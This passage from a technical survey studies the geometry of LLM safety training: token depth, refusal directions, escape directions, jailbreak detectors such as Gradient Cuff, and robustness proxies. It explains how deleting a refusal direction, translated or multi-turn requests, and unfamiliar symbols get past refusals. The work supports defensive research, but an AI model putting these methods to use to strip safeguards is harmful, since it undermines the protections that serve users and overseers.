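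*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), an earlier account, gives position a larger role, arguing that early tokens get stronger gradients because they depend on shorter chains of computation and influence every later prediction. A surprising token late in the response should get a strong gradient if predictability determines gradient strength, but a weak one if position does. Recovery examples contain such a token, a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer, and training on 256 such examples was enough to change the model's behaviour 40 tokens in. This favours predictability, although nobody measured the gradients in that experiment.

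### Stronger suppression along the whole answer

The training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reaches late tokens without using recovery examples. It sorts preference pairs by difficulty, where a pair is easy if the untrained model's answer already resembles the safe response more than the unsafe one. DPO then runs in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones. Each stage also starts with its easier pairs, and uses the previous stage's model instead of the original as the reference model.

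To measure depth, the paper uses suppression, which is the drop in the log-probability of each token of an unsafe response:

δ(t) = log P_before(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) − log P_after(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

If a token's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.03, its suppression is ln 20, or about 3.0. Averaged over three models and positions 20 to 100, suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum, which correspond to typical probability reductions of about 27-fold and 8,100-fold.

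The figure of 3.3 means that ordinary DPO had a large effect deep into the response, which is hard to reconcile with the theorem about late positions. However, the responses came from the same dataset as the training pairs, and DPO directly lowers the probability of such responses.

The curriculum also probably did not shift the effect towards later tokens. Total suppression grew about threefold and suppression at positions 20 to 100 grew 2.7-fold, so the later positions' share of the total hardly changed. The curriculum seems to have made suppression stronger everywhere, which still helps because an attacker who gets past the opening meets more resistance. But a geometric study would have to distinguish stronger training from deeper training, since doubling the change in slope at every position would leave its relative distribution along the response the same.

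Suppression also measures only one wording. If a model stops writing "gather" and writes "collect" instead, suppression at that token is high but the instructions are just as harmful. Tests that start the response with harmful text don't have this weakness. In these tests, the curriculum reduced the rate of harmful answers from 41.6% to 29.1% in Llama 3 8B and from 60.0% to 23.5% in Qwen3 8B. The 29.1% is still well above the rate with recovery examples in Llama 2, though the models and tests differ.

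### Repeating the measurement along the response

The original Llama 2 chat model and its recovery-trained version could have nearly the same refusal margin at the first response token, with the same slope and curvature, even if they differ as much as the table shows. The researcher therefore has to measure the margin again after, say, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 tokens of a harmful answer, while perturbing only the prompt.

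The definition of the margin has to change as the response gets longer. At the start, the alternative to refusing is an opening such as "Sure", but after "Step 1: Gather the" it is the next words of the instructions. In their training method, Lyu and colleagues make a suitable comparison between the average log-probability of the harmful continuation and that of the most likely of four refusals.

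If the margin compares single tokens, checking more positions takes no extra forward passes, because a transformer predicts the next token at every position in one pass. The 301 passes in the earlier example therefore cover the whole answer, though each takes longer because the text is longer. Slopes need a separate backward pass for each position, and multi-token refusals need additional forward passes.

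If training is shallow in the token sense, the geometry of the margin should differ between the "before" and "after" models at the start of the response, and the difference should mostly disappear within the first 20 tokens or so. In a recovery-trained model, the difference should persist. The slope with respect to the prompt may also fall along the response because the model relies more on what it has already written. Comparing it with the slope in the "before" model at the same position accounts for this.

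Token position is a poor guide in models that deliberate before they answer. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. Training mostly affects the assessment and the decision. When they forced the decision to be "refuse", every reply was safe, even before training. In such a model, the margin that matters is the one just before the decision, which may come dozens of tokens into the output. At token 20 the model may still be deliberating while an ordinary chat model is already answering, so comparing their margins there would be misleading.

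*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests also measuring at the few header tokens that chat formats place at the start of each model response. When these tokens are inserted again partway through a harmful answer, the model's activations at them separate harmful from harmless text far more clearly than those at the last word of the answer. This signal grows stronger as the answer gets longer. A model may therefore still carry a clear internal signal that an answer is harmful while it continues writing it. A margin measured at a reinserted header could look deep even if the margin in the running text looked shallow, so researchers should state which one they report.

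### One refusal direction or several

The evidence on directions comes from the vectors inside the model. Arditi and colleagues, whose single refusal direction featured earlier, find it by subtraction. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) gives their formula as

v = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Dividing v by its length gives a direction r. Subtracting an activation x's component along r deletes that direction from x, leaving x − (x·r)r. For example, if activations have two numbers, the harmful mean is (3, 1) and the harmless mean is (0, 1), then r is (1, 0), and deleting it turns the activation (2.5, 4) into (0, 4).

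In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) repeated the subtraction for 11 sets of prompts. Some prompts were harmful, while others asked for things the model could not do or left out necessary information. In Gemma 2 9B, the resulting directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any one of these directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more often both when it should and when it should not. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal.

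The cosines are hard to interpret because most of the directions are computed using the same set of harmless prompts. Suppose two refusal categories have means a and b, the harmless set has mean c, and these three vectors are perpendicular and equal in length. The directions a − c and b − c then have a cosine of exactly 0.5, even though the two categories have nothing in common. Values of 0.4 to 0.6 are therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

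The deletion results are more informative. When Joad and colleagues deleted the direction for safety refusals, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests but still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Deleting a direction built from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusals much more broadly. Refusal therefore involves more than the safety direction, though safety refusals may depend on little else.

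*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) uses optimisation to search for refusal directions and finds cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. A two-dimensional cone is the wedge between two directions, and any direction within it can control refusal. Because the search selects directions that have this effect, it shows that several can control refusal, but not how many the model normally uses.

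If refusal depends on one direction r, the refusal margin m should be steep along r and nearly flat along everything else. At a middle layer, a researcher can compute

share = (∇m·r)² / ‖∇m‖²

A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have an expected share of 0.02%. A share near 100% would mean that the local slope lies almost entirely along r. For a five-dimensional cone, the researcher would add up the shares of five perpendicular directions spanning it. A low share at one layer would not contradict the deletion results, because the deletions are large steps and apply at every layer. The margin might be flat close to the prompt and fall steeply along r further out. Measuring the margin after finite steps along r, up to the distance between the harmful and harmless means, would detect this.

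The test should be run at a middle layer because one direction there can correspond to different directions in the embeddings of different prompts. Counting switched gates won't work for this test because deleting a single direction can switch many gates. If r accounts for 10% of an activation's length and the gates' weights point in random directions, deleting r changes each gate's input by about 10% of its spread. By the formula in the previous section, about 349 of a layer's 11,008 gates would switch.

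### Clusters and weight changes

Jain and colleagues measured both slopes and the clusters that safety training produces. For each prompt, they subtracted the distance to the average safe activation from the distance to the average unsafe one, so a positive result means the prompt is closer to the safe group. After safety training, the two groups formed separate clusters, especially in the later layers. In the cipher model, the gap between them was larger under DPO and unlearning than under supervised training. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 also showed clusters.

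To find the cause, they examined ΔW, the change in the first weight matrix of the last two feed-forward blocks. Its outputs pointed mostly in directions that the old matrix hardly ever produced, much more so than in a model given only further instruction training. It also acted mainly on unsafe prompts, through a few input directions. In the simplest case, with one input direction v and one new output direction u, ΔW adds σ·u·(v·a) to the layer's output for an input a. With σ = 2, this moves the output by 1.6 along u for an unsafe prompt with v·a = 0.8, but by only 0.02 for a safe prompt with v·a = 0.01.

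The new term responds only to movement along v, so training should change the margin's gradient, measured at the input to that layer, mostly along v and a few directions like it. If the change is spread over hundreds of directions instead, the training is not shallow in this sense, or other layers account for much of the change.

The spread of activations within each group also changed. After safety training, a single direction accounted for nearly 62% of the spread of the unsafe activations, compared with 12% for the safe ones. The main direction of spread within a group need not be the direction that separates it from another group, so this result is different from Arditi and colleagues'. For example, if the unsafe activations are (5, −3), (5, 0) and (5, 3) and the safe ones surround (0, 0), the groups differ along the first axis, while the unsafe group spreads along the second. The stock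 reply may partly explain why the unsafe activations spread mostly along one direction, as it may partly explain the slopes.

### Overlapping subspaces

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They investigated whether a developer could protect safety by identifying the weight directions responsible for it and keeping further training away from them. They took the difference in weights between each base model and its aligned version, ranked the directions of that difference by size, and compared later updates with the largest ones.

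In one experiment, aligned models were fine-tuned on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples. In Qwen 2.5 3B, this raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. When only the part of the update within the larger half of the alignment directions was kept, accuracy was 65% and harmfulness 1.69, so about a third of the gain in mathematics and two-fifths of the added harm remained. Removing parts of the update likewise reduced harm only when it also reduced accuracy.

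They also compared whole subspaces, meaning the sets of directions that contain most of an update or most of a group's activations. If Q and R are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, with k and l columns, then

overlap = ‖QᵀR‖² / min(k, l)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Two planes that share one line, and are otherwise perpendicular, have an overlap of 0.5. In a space of 100 dimensions, two random planes would average 0.02. The aligned models' largest overlap was between harmful and useful updates, not between harmful updates and the alignment update that they undo. In activations, two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with mathematics problems.

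The weight results are a serious problem for defences that try to isolate a safety subspace. The activation results are weaker evidence against a refusal direction, because overlap ignores where the points are within a subspace. If harmful prompts are all at +1 on a line and harmless ones are all at −1, both groups span the same line and their overlap is 1, the maximum, yet a threshold at zero separates them perfectly. The activation results are therefore compatible with Jain and colleagues' clusters and with toxicity detection from Llama's gates.

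Jain and colleagues started from a model that already followed instructions, while Ponkshe and colleagues measured alignment from the pretrained model. The largest directions Ponkshe and colleagues found therefore include much that has nothing to do with refusal. Even the versions they trained specifically for safety started from pretrained models.

Ponkshe and colleagues write that harmful prompts do not activate distinct "linear regions", by which they mean parts of activation space, compared by subspace overlap. They did not count or locate the linear regions of a piecewise-linear network, so their results are not evidence that region density stays the same after safety training. The results make the cookery controls more important, because if safety and general learning share the same weight directions, safety training may well change the geometry around harmless prompts too.

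### Fine-tuning's share of a response

None of these measures shows how much fine-tuning affects a particular prompt. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, designed one that does, called the tuning contribution. They run the prompt through the fine-tuned model and, at each layer, feed the same activations into the matching layer of the pretrained model. The pretrained layer's output is the pretraining component, and the difference between the two layers' outputs is the fine-tuning component. For the last token, they add up each component over all the layers and compute

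TuCo = ‖sum of fine-tuning components‖ / (‖sum of pretraining components‖ + ‖sum of fine-tuning components‖)

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the pretraining components add up to (4, 0) and the fine-tuning components to (1, 0), TuCo is 1/5. Because the components are added before the norm is taken, opposite changes cancel. If one layer adds (1, 0) and a later one adds (−1, 0), TuCo is zero, although fine-tuning changed everything in between.

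TuCo fell when Nuti and colleagues added optimised attack strings to harmful requests, translated the requests into languages with little training data, or placed many examples of harmful behaviour before the requests. It was also lower for attacks that succeeded. In four of six models, a randomly chosen successful attack had a lower TuCo than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 83% to 94% of the time. This fell to 66% for the larger Vicuna model and 51% for Llama 3 8B, where almost no attacks succeeded.

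Part of this may reflect the presence of an attack string rather than whether the attack succeeded. In Llama 2 7B, 0.19% of harmful requests succeeded without an attack string, compared with 16.36% with one. TuCo perfectly separated prompts with the string from those without it. A fairer test would compare successes and failures among prompts that all contain an attack string.

TuCo is a natural alternative to geometric measures because it requires only about two forward passes per prompt. It normally covers all fine-tuning, but a researcher could isolate the effect of safety training by replacing the pretrained model with one that has had instruction training but no safety training. A low TuCo doesn't guarantee that the geometry is unchanged. Nuti and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between the two models' final activations, but it contains a factor that grows exponentially with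 the number of layers, and it limits the size of the difference, not its slope. For example, a difference of 0.01·sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. Any failures that geometry predicts and TuCo misses are likely to be on prompts where fine-tuning's contribution is small but changes quickly nearby.

### Narrow coverage

The translation results also suggest that coverage is uneven, because fine-tuning appears to do less outside English. In six of the seven models tested, English requests had a higher TuCo than Swahili and Malayalam ones in nearly every comparison. In Llama 2 13B, TuCo was highest for English, followed by Japanese and Hungarian, and lowest for Swahili and Malayalam, which matches how common the languages are on the web. In Gemma 7B, however, Japanese requests usually had a lower TuCo than Swahili and Malayalam ones.

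Coverage is also uneven across topics. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* grouped prompts by type of harm and counted a type as rare if it made up less than 5% of the training data. After standard DPO, models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of test prompts of rare types and 16.5% of the others. The curriculum reduced these rates to 7.5% and 4.4%. This narrowed the gap from 13 percentage points to 3, but models still gave harmful answers about 1.7 times as often on the rare types. Some of these types may simply be harder to recognize, since requests for malware, for instance, can look a lot like ordinary programming questions.

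The problem is clearer in attacks that spread a harmful request over many messages. Ma and colleagues trained several defences on five kinds of these attacks. X-Boundary, one of the rival methods they tested, raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of safe responses to these kinds from 54.5% to 97.9%, but only from 38.0% to 52.0% on conversations written by human attackers. The best version of their own method reached 71.1% on the human-written conversations, but it also refused 50% of the harmless requests in one test, up from 30%. Broader coverage may therefore come partly from refusing more requests of every kind. Anthropic's training against blackmail, which did not improve results on separate audits, suggests that narrow coverage is not limited to refusals.

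In Jain and colleagues' cipher model, the safety mechanism stayed in place, but some prompts with unfamiliar symbols did not trigger it. The researchers gave the model new task symbols that meant the same as old ones but had never appeared in safety training, much as a harmful request in Swahili means the same as one in English. When the model failed to refuse these prompts, ΔW had hardly any effect on them, and their activations resembled those of safe prompts.

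A measurement around an English prompt can't show whether safety fine-tuning covered the same request in Swahili, because the translation differs in nearly every token and so lies far outside any neighbourhood in which slope or curvature is informative. To measure coverage, the researcher has to measure separately around each form of the request, such as English, Swahili, code and a version spread over several messages, and compare the models from before and after fine-tuning on each form. Where coverage is missing, the two models should have almost the same refusal margin, slope and curvature. Some of the forms should be absent from the safety data, or the comparison would only confirm coverage the developers already knew about.

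The three kinds of depth also need to vary separately. The curriculum both increased late suppression and improved results on rare topics, so a geometric measure that tracked its models could be responding to either change. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples mainly change token depth. Adding translated refusals, without any harmful openings, would mainly change coverage. If a geometric measure responded to the recovery examples but not to the translations, it would be tracking token depth, and a good result would not show that the safety training covers Swahili.

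## Testing whether geometry predicts jailbreaks

A developer could use geometry to flag jailbreaks as they arrive, by measuring it around each prompt and rejecting prompts that look like attacks. They could also use it before release to rank models by how well they resist jailbreaks, by measuring it around plain harmful requests that the models refuse. A measurement that works for flagging may not work for ranking. Suppose attackers can find five working prompts for one model and five thousand for another, and the refusal margin is equally steep around all of them. A slope detector would work equally well on both models, but the slopes wouldn't show that the second model is far easier to break.

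### Directions from refusing to answering

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) gives the most developed theory of how a refused prompt relates to later jailbreaks. It defines refusal-escape directions as small changes to the input embeddings that move a model towards answering while it still represents the request as harmful.

The definition starts from the gradient g of an answering score, which is essentially the refusal margin with its sign reversed. Part of g points in directions that change how harmful the request looks to the model, and removing that part leaves the escape direction. If a single unit vector u captures the model's reading of harm, then

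R = g − (g·u)u

Suppose the input has two coordinates, h for how harmful the request is and s for its style, and the answering score changes by −2h + 1.1s. Then g is (−2, 1.1), u is (1, 0) and R is (0, 1.1). If the refusal margin is 2.2, dividing it by the length of g gives a distance of 0.96. But most of that step makes the request less harmful, and answering a harmless request is not a jailbreak. Dividing the margin by the length of R gives 2, which is a better estimate of how far a jailbreak has to move the input. This estimate can only be computed if u can be identified.

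Chen and colleagues also trace R through the model. At each layer, they split the sensitivity of the answering score into a part along the harmfulness directions and a remainder. The remainder at the input is the sum of "leakage" from each layer and a "terminal source" at the end. In the example, one layer might compute h′ = h − 0.3s and s′ = s, with a final score of −2h′ + 0.5s′. Style then contributes 0.6 through h′ (leakage) and 0.5 directly (the terminal source). If the layer computed h′ = h + 0.25s instead, the two contributions would cancel and R would be zero.

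In a Llama-type model, the leakage divides further into contributions from normalisation, attention, the feed-forward blocks and the residual connections. The decomposition is exact for any differentiable model because it is the chain rule with a projection at each step. It shows where the sensitivity comes from, but gives no reason to expect the sensitivity to be large.

### The trade-off theorem

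According to Chen and colleagues, the contributions from normalisation, wiring and the terminal source vanish only under special conditions. Otherwise, to remove escape directions altogether, training would have to make the attention and feed-forward blocks cancel these contributions around every harmful prompt and still produce useful answers to harmless ones.

The theorem gives the conditions under which these two demands conflict. It assumes that all the functions involved are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. An analytic function's values on any small open region determine its values throughout a connected domain. For example, a polynomial that is zero everywhere between 0 and 1 is zero everywhere. So if the blocks cancel exactly around harmful prompts, their behaviour around harmless prompts is already fixed. No setting of the weights can then satisfy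 both demands unless useful answers require that same behaviour.

This argument depends on the suppression being exact. The function e^(10(x − 3)) is analytic and equals 1 at x = 3, but between 0 and 1 it never exceeds about two billionths. Similarly, a model could make its escape directions negligible around harmful prompts and remain useful elsewhere. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that partial suppression may be enough in practice, and that they have not proved the two demands differ in every actual model.

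The theorem is even weaker for ReLU networks, because they are analytic only inside a single linear region. The function max(0, x − 1) is zero below 1 and rises above it, so one bend is enough to remove the conflict. The theorem does cover SiLU networks, which have no sharp bends.

### Early switches on the way to a jailbreak

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on five models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, using five types of attack. For each combination, they collected 100 pairs of a harmful prompt that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. They padded the prompts to equal length with all-zero embeddings and moved in a straight line from the refused prompt to the jailbreak, while a separate safety model judged the outputs. For many of the 2,500 pairs, the model switched to a harmful answer within the first 5% of the path.

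This seems to favour local measurements, although 5% of the path is probably a larger change than its length suggests. If an attack only adds 50 tokens with embeddings of similar length, 5% of the path moves the whole prompt by 0.05 × √50, or about a third of the length of one token's embedding. But the added tokens start at zero, and the normalisation step before the first attention block removes much of the effect of a vector's length, so a token at 5% of its full length can reach that block at much more than 5% strength. The path also starts from the padded prompt, not the one the model originally refused, so the padding may account for some early switches.

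The choice of harmfulness direction is a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues set u to the direction of g at the original, unpadded prompt because they assume that an aligned model's decision there depends mainly on harm. This makes R zero by construction at that prompt, which is where a developer would want to measure it.

After padding, R was no longer zero, and it accounted for nearly all of the local change in the answering score along the path. Much of this may be due to the set-up. The chosen u has no component at the padded positions, so any influence of an added token counts as escape, even if the token makes the request look less harmful. The terminal source contributed most consistently, but a single direction is unlikely to capture everything a model represents about harm, and the terminal source can include whatever that direction misses.

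All 2,500 attacks had also succeeded. To show that R predicts jailbreaks, researchers would need to find that it differs between successful and failed attacks. Chen and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. They also suggest finding the harmfulness direction u independently, for instance by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones. R could then be measured at the original prompt and compared with what happens later.

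### Maps of refusal under noise

Other research examines the area around successful jailbreak prompts. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Pin-Yu Chen, 2026) maps how often Vicuna 7B, an early chat model built on Llama 2, answers when noise shifts a prompt's embeddings. For each map, Chen uses two random directions, v₁ and v₂, and adds α·v₁ + β·v₂ to every token's embedding. The height at (α, β) is the share of responses that contain no stock refusal phrase.

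The map averaged over 100 ordinary prompts is flat and close to 1, meaning the model keeps answering. The map averaged over 100 jailbreak prompts found by an automated search peaks at the centre and falls quickly. A small random shift is often enough to make the model refuse again.

This is compatible with Jain and colleagues' finding that safety training lowered the slope around unsafe prompts. They measured around plain unsafe prompts, which the model refused, whereas the peaks surround attack prompts, which it answered. A model could refuse across a broad, flat area but comply at a few narrow peaks, which an automated search would find.

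Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, built a detector on this difference. They define the refusal loss of a prompt as

φ(x) = 1 − (probability that the model refuses x)

The detector estimates φ by sampling several responses and looking for refusal phrases. If more than half are refusals, it rejects the prompt. Otherwise it adds random vectors to the embeddings, samples again, and estimates the slope of φ from the differences. It rejects the prompt if the slope is above a threshold. The developer sets this threshold using ordinary prompts, so that the detector rejects less than a chosen share of them, such as 5%.

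On Vicuna, the detector reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 76.7% to 25.7%, so it stopped about two-thirds of the attempts that would have worked. Its usefulness depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak that would otherwise work, and the detector refuses 5% of ordinary prompts. Out of a million prompts, it would stop about 670 jailbreaks and refuse about 50,000 ordinary prompts.

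The detector also needs many responses. Sampling ten at the prompt and ten at each of ten shifted points requires 110 in total. Hu and colleagues report that when queries run in parallel, ten times as many can take only 1.3 times as long.

### What the detector may be detecting

A steep φ doesn't necessarily mean a steep refusal margin, because the factor σ(m)·(1 − σ(m)) from earlier flattens φ wherever the model is confident. An ordinary prompt that the model answers confidently might have a margin of −8, while a jailbreak that barely works might have a margin of −1. If the margin were equally steep around both prompts, φ would be almost 600 times steeper around the jailbreak.

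Sampling noise adds to this effect. With ten responses at each point, the difference between two estimates of φ has a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p)/10), where p is the probability of refusal. This is 0.134 for a prompt that the model refuses 10% of the time, and 0.004 for one that it refuses once in 10,000. A prompt near the boundary would therefore appear steeper than an ordinary one even if φ were flat around both.

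So the detector may work largely because successful jailbreaks are close to the boundary between refusing and complying. Hu and colleagues find that rejecting prompts with φ below 0.5 has only a limited effect on its own. But a prompt that the model refuses 20% of the time passes that filter, even though it is much closer to the boundary than an ordinary prompt. A fairer comparison would use a threshold on the refusal margin, set to refuse the same share of ordinary prompts as the detector does. The margin takes one forward pass to compute, and if it caught the same attacks, the slope would add nothing.

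Pin-Yu Chen, who co-wrote *Gradient Cuff*, compared it with other defences on Vicuna. Only Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter substantially reduced attacks while keeping the quality of ordinary answers about the same. Token Highlighter takes the gradient of the model's score for an affirmative opening, finds the prompt tokens with the largest gradients, and shrinks their embeddings. It adds far less computation than sampling around every prompt, which suggests that a gradient can be useful for defence even without a full map. But both methods respond to a prompt an attacker has already written, so their success is not evidence that geometry can rank models.

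### Attention dimension and failed refusals

Balestriero and colleagues found that a different geometric property correlates with failed refusals. They estimate the dimension of the attention output by counting the attention weights that exceed a tenth of the largest one.

Balestriero and colleagues took 280 toxic prompts, with an average dimension of 140, and altered each several times. Another language model judged whether Llama 2's output was toxic. The more an alteration raised a prompt's dimension, the more often Llama 2 produced toxic text. The researchers suspect that safety training covers only a small part of the embedding space, and that prompts with a higher dimension are more likely to fall outside that part.

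That explanation is plausible, but the correlation doesn't establish it. Alterations that raise the dimension may also make the text less like the safety data, and a simple measure of how improbable the text is might predict the failures just as well. Because the dimension is measured on the altered prompt, it could help to flag attacks, but the dimension of the original prompt might not predict them.

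### One model, two very different attack rates

The strongest evidence against ranking models by their slope at refused prompts comes from the cipher models of Jain and colleagues. Jain and colleagues tried three types of jailbreak on each of the six safety-trained models. A mixed-task attack pairs a safe task symbol with an unsafe one. A mixed-text attack combines a safe subject with an unsafe one by drawing text from both branches of the grammar. An unfamiliar-symbol attack uses the new task symbols from the previous section. The table gives the success rates.

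| Training | Learning rate | Mixed task | Mixed text | Unfamiliar symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Higher | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Unlearning | Lower | 51.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| DPO | Higher | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| DPO | Lower | 56.1% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Supervised | Higher | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised | Lower | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |

Jain and colleagues argue that a lower slope makes attacks harder. The mixed-task results fit this, because supervised training reduced the slope at unsafe prompts the least and its models were the easiest to attack. But against the DPO model with the higher learning rate, 97.2% of mixed-text attacks succeeded and only 31.5% of mixed-task ones did. The drop in that model's slope at plain unsafe prompts can't by itself explain both rates.

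The ranking of the two DPO models also depends on the attack. The one with the higher learning rate is safer against mixed-task attacks but slightly less safe against the other two types, and the unlearning models show the same reversal. The differences in the last two columns are small (2.5 to 6.2 percentage points), but if they are real, no single score for each model, geometric or otherwise, could rank these pairs correctly for all three attacks.

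A likely reason is that the attacks are far from the plain unsafe prompts where the slope was measured. Successful attacks produced activations similar to those of safe prompts, as unfamiliar symbols did in the previous section, and the stronger types of attack produced more similar activations. The slopes of successful attacks also began to overlap with those of safe prompts. The slope at a plain unsafe prompt may therefore describe the area around that prompt correctly but be irrelevant to an attack that the model processes as a safe request.

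Some attacks stay close to the original prompt, such as swapping one word. If a study pools these with role-play scripts and translations, the average correlation could be weak even when the correlation for nearby attacks is strong.

### Flat gradients that hide weak spots

Even for nearby attacks, a low slope can be misleading. Researchers who study image classifiers call this problem gradient masking. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide an attacker. But the classifier itself is as easy to fool as before, and a tiny change can still alter its input. For example, changing a pixel from 0.449 to 0.451 moves the rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5.

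Attackers can get round the flat gradient by taking larger steps, by testing random changes, or by finding an altered image that fools a similar classifier that has no rounding step. Several defences for image classifiers looked strong against gradient-based attacks and then failed against these methods.

Refusals in language models can have similar plateaus, even though the models have no such rounding step. Suppose the refusal margin at a prompt is 5 and falls with a slope of 0.1, but the slope steepens to 10 beyond a distance of 0.3. Dividing the margin by the slope at the prompt predicts that refusal will hold up to a distance of 50, but it fails at 0.8. The finite-step formula from earlier would detect the steepening with a step of 1 in each direction, which gives a curvature of −6.9, but not with a step of 0.1, which gives zero.

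Masking would be a particular risk if developers began training models to have low slopes around harmful prompts, since a model can achieve that by moving the steep part slightly further out. Two checks from work on image classifiers carry over:

- Attacks that don't use gradients should not succeed more often than gradient-based attacks allowed to make changes of the same size. If they do, the gradient is probably hiding something.
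- As the allowed change to the embeddings grows, a gradient-based attack should eventually succeed. If it never does, the attack is failing to find changes that must exist, and its failure at small distances is not evidence of safety.

### Asking plainly is a strong baseline

A geometric measure is worth computing only if it ranks models better than simpler tests do. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) set a high standard in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*. They attacked 33 open models with 300 harmful requests, using six attack methods that together produced 727 prompts per request. They counted a request as a success for the attacker if any of its prompts worked. This took almost half an hour of computing per request on a high-end graphics card, so they looked for quicker tests that would rank the models in the same order.

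The simplest test was to ask each harmful question once, unaltered. Few models answered more than 5% of these plain requests, but across model families the models' ranking on this test had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking under the full set of attacks. The other two tests had correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. One forced the response to begin with an affirmative phrase. The other optimised the input embeddings directly, which makes it the closest of the three to a geometric measurement. Plain requests also gave the best ranking of checkpoints from a single safety fine-tuning run.

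Optimising the embeddings worked better with fewer than 50 requests, because a robust model may answer so few plain requests that a small sample includes no failures. If a model answers 2% of plain requests, a sample of ten will include no failures 82% of the time, while a sample of 300 will almost always include at least one.

The same problem returns as models improve. A model that answers one plain request in 1,000 would show no failures on 300 requests about 74% of the time, and in those cases it would look the same as a model that answers one in 10,000. Beyer and colleagues expect more robust models to need more requests. They tested only fairly small models, many of them variants of Llama 3 8B, so the 0.94 may not hold for larger or newer ones. Geometry is most likely to be useful for models that refuse almost every plain request.

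The refusal margin is a natural measure to try next on such models, because it can be measured even when the model never fails. Li and Liu (2025) find in *Logit-Gap Steering* that alignment widens this margin on 97.5% to 99.8% of harmful prompts in three small models, but their evidence that the margin tracks attack success comes from attacks designed to reduce it. The margin's ability to rank models under independent attacks remains to be tested. A margin measured at the first response token would probably also miss differences in token depth.

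### Predicting from similar models

A developer can also predict how a new model will fail from models that behave like it. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, gave the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers and turned each response into a vector. They define the distance between models i and j over m prompts as

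D = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ / √m

where μᵢ contains model i's average response vector for each prompt. This is a geometry of models, not of the inputs around a prompt, and it requires no access to the weights.

They used 79 of the models to test predictions. In each of 200 random splits, they treated 50 models as already evaluated and predicted the attack success rates of the other 29 from their positions. One task was to pick out the most vulnerable quarter, scored by the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing would get about 0.25. With five prompts, position alone scored 0.67, compared with 0.59 for counting how many of the five attacks worked. With 50 prompts, combining position and counting scored 0.94, but counting alone did almost as well.

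The geometry therefore helps more when a developer can run only a handful of prompts. Harmless prompts worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, which suggests that a model's general style of answering contains information about its safety. The method may do less well on a new kind of model that resembles none of those already evaluated. Measuring the geometry around a prompt might also help in this case, because it doesn't require similar models for comparison.

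Helm and colleagues repeated the experiment with one model, Gemma 3 4B, and 100 different system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. Attack success ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%, although the weights were identical. Measuring around the harmful request alone would give the same result for all 100 system prompts. To predict jailbreaks in a deployed product, researchers have to include its system prompt when they measure the margin, slope or curvature.

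## Testing whether geometry predicts loss of safety after further training

Unlike a jailbreak, further training changes the model's weights. The effect of an update depends on how the weights produce the output as well as on the output itself. A measure that predicts jailbreaks well could therefore still fail to predict which models will become unsafe when a customer fine-tunes them.

### One function, two responses to training

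Take f(x) = abx, a network with two weights and no bends. With a = 1 and b = 1 it computes f(x) = x, and with a = 10 and b = 0.1 it computes exactly the same thing. Now train it towards a target y with the squared error ½(abx − y)². One small step of gradient descent at learning rate η changes the product ab by approximately

Δ(ab) ≈ −η · (abx − y) · x · (a² + b²)

The last factor is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second. With x = 1, y = 2 and η = 0.001, the product goes from 1 to 1.002 in the first network and to 1.100 in the second. If an output above 1.05 meant complying with a harmful request, both networks would refuse before the step and only the second would comply after it.

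Parameter curvature can distinguish the two networks, but slope, input curvature, region counts and refusal rates can't, because they depend only on f. When the network fits its target exactly, the largest second derivative of the loss with respect to the weights is (a² + b²)x², which contains the same factor.

The size of the gap also depends on the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales the gradient so that its first step moves every weight by about η. The product then changes by about η(a + b), which is 2η in one network and 10.1η in the other, so the gap shrinks from fiftyfold to fivefold.

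### Hair-trigger models

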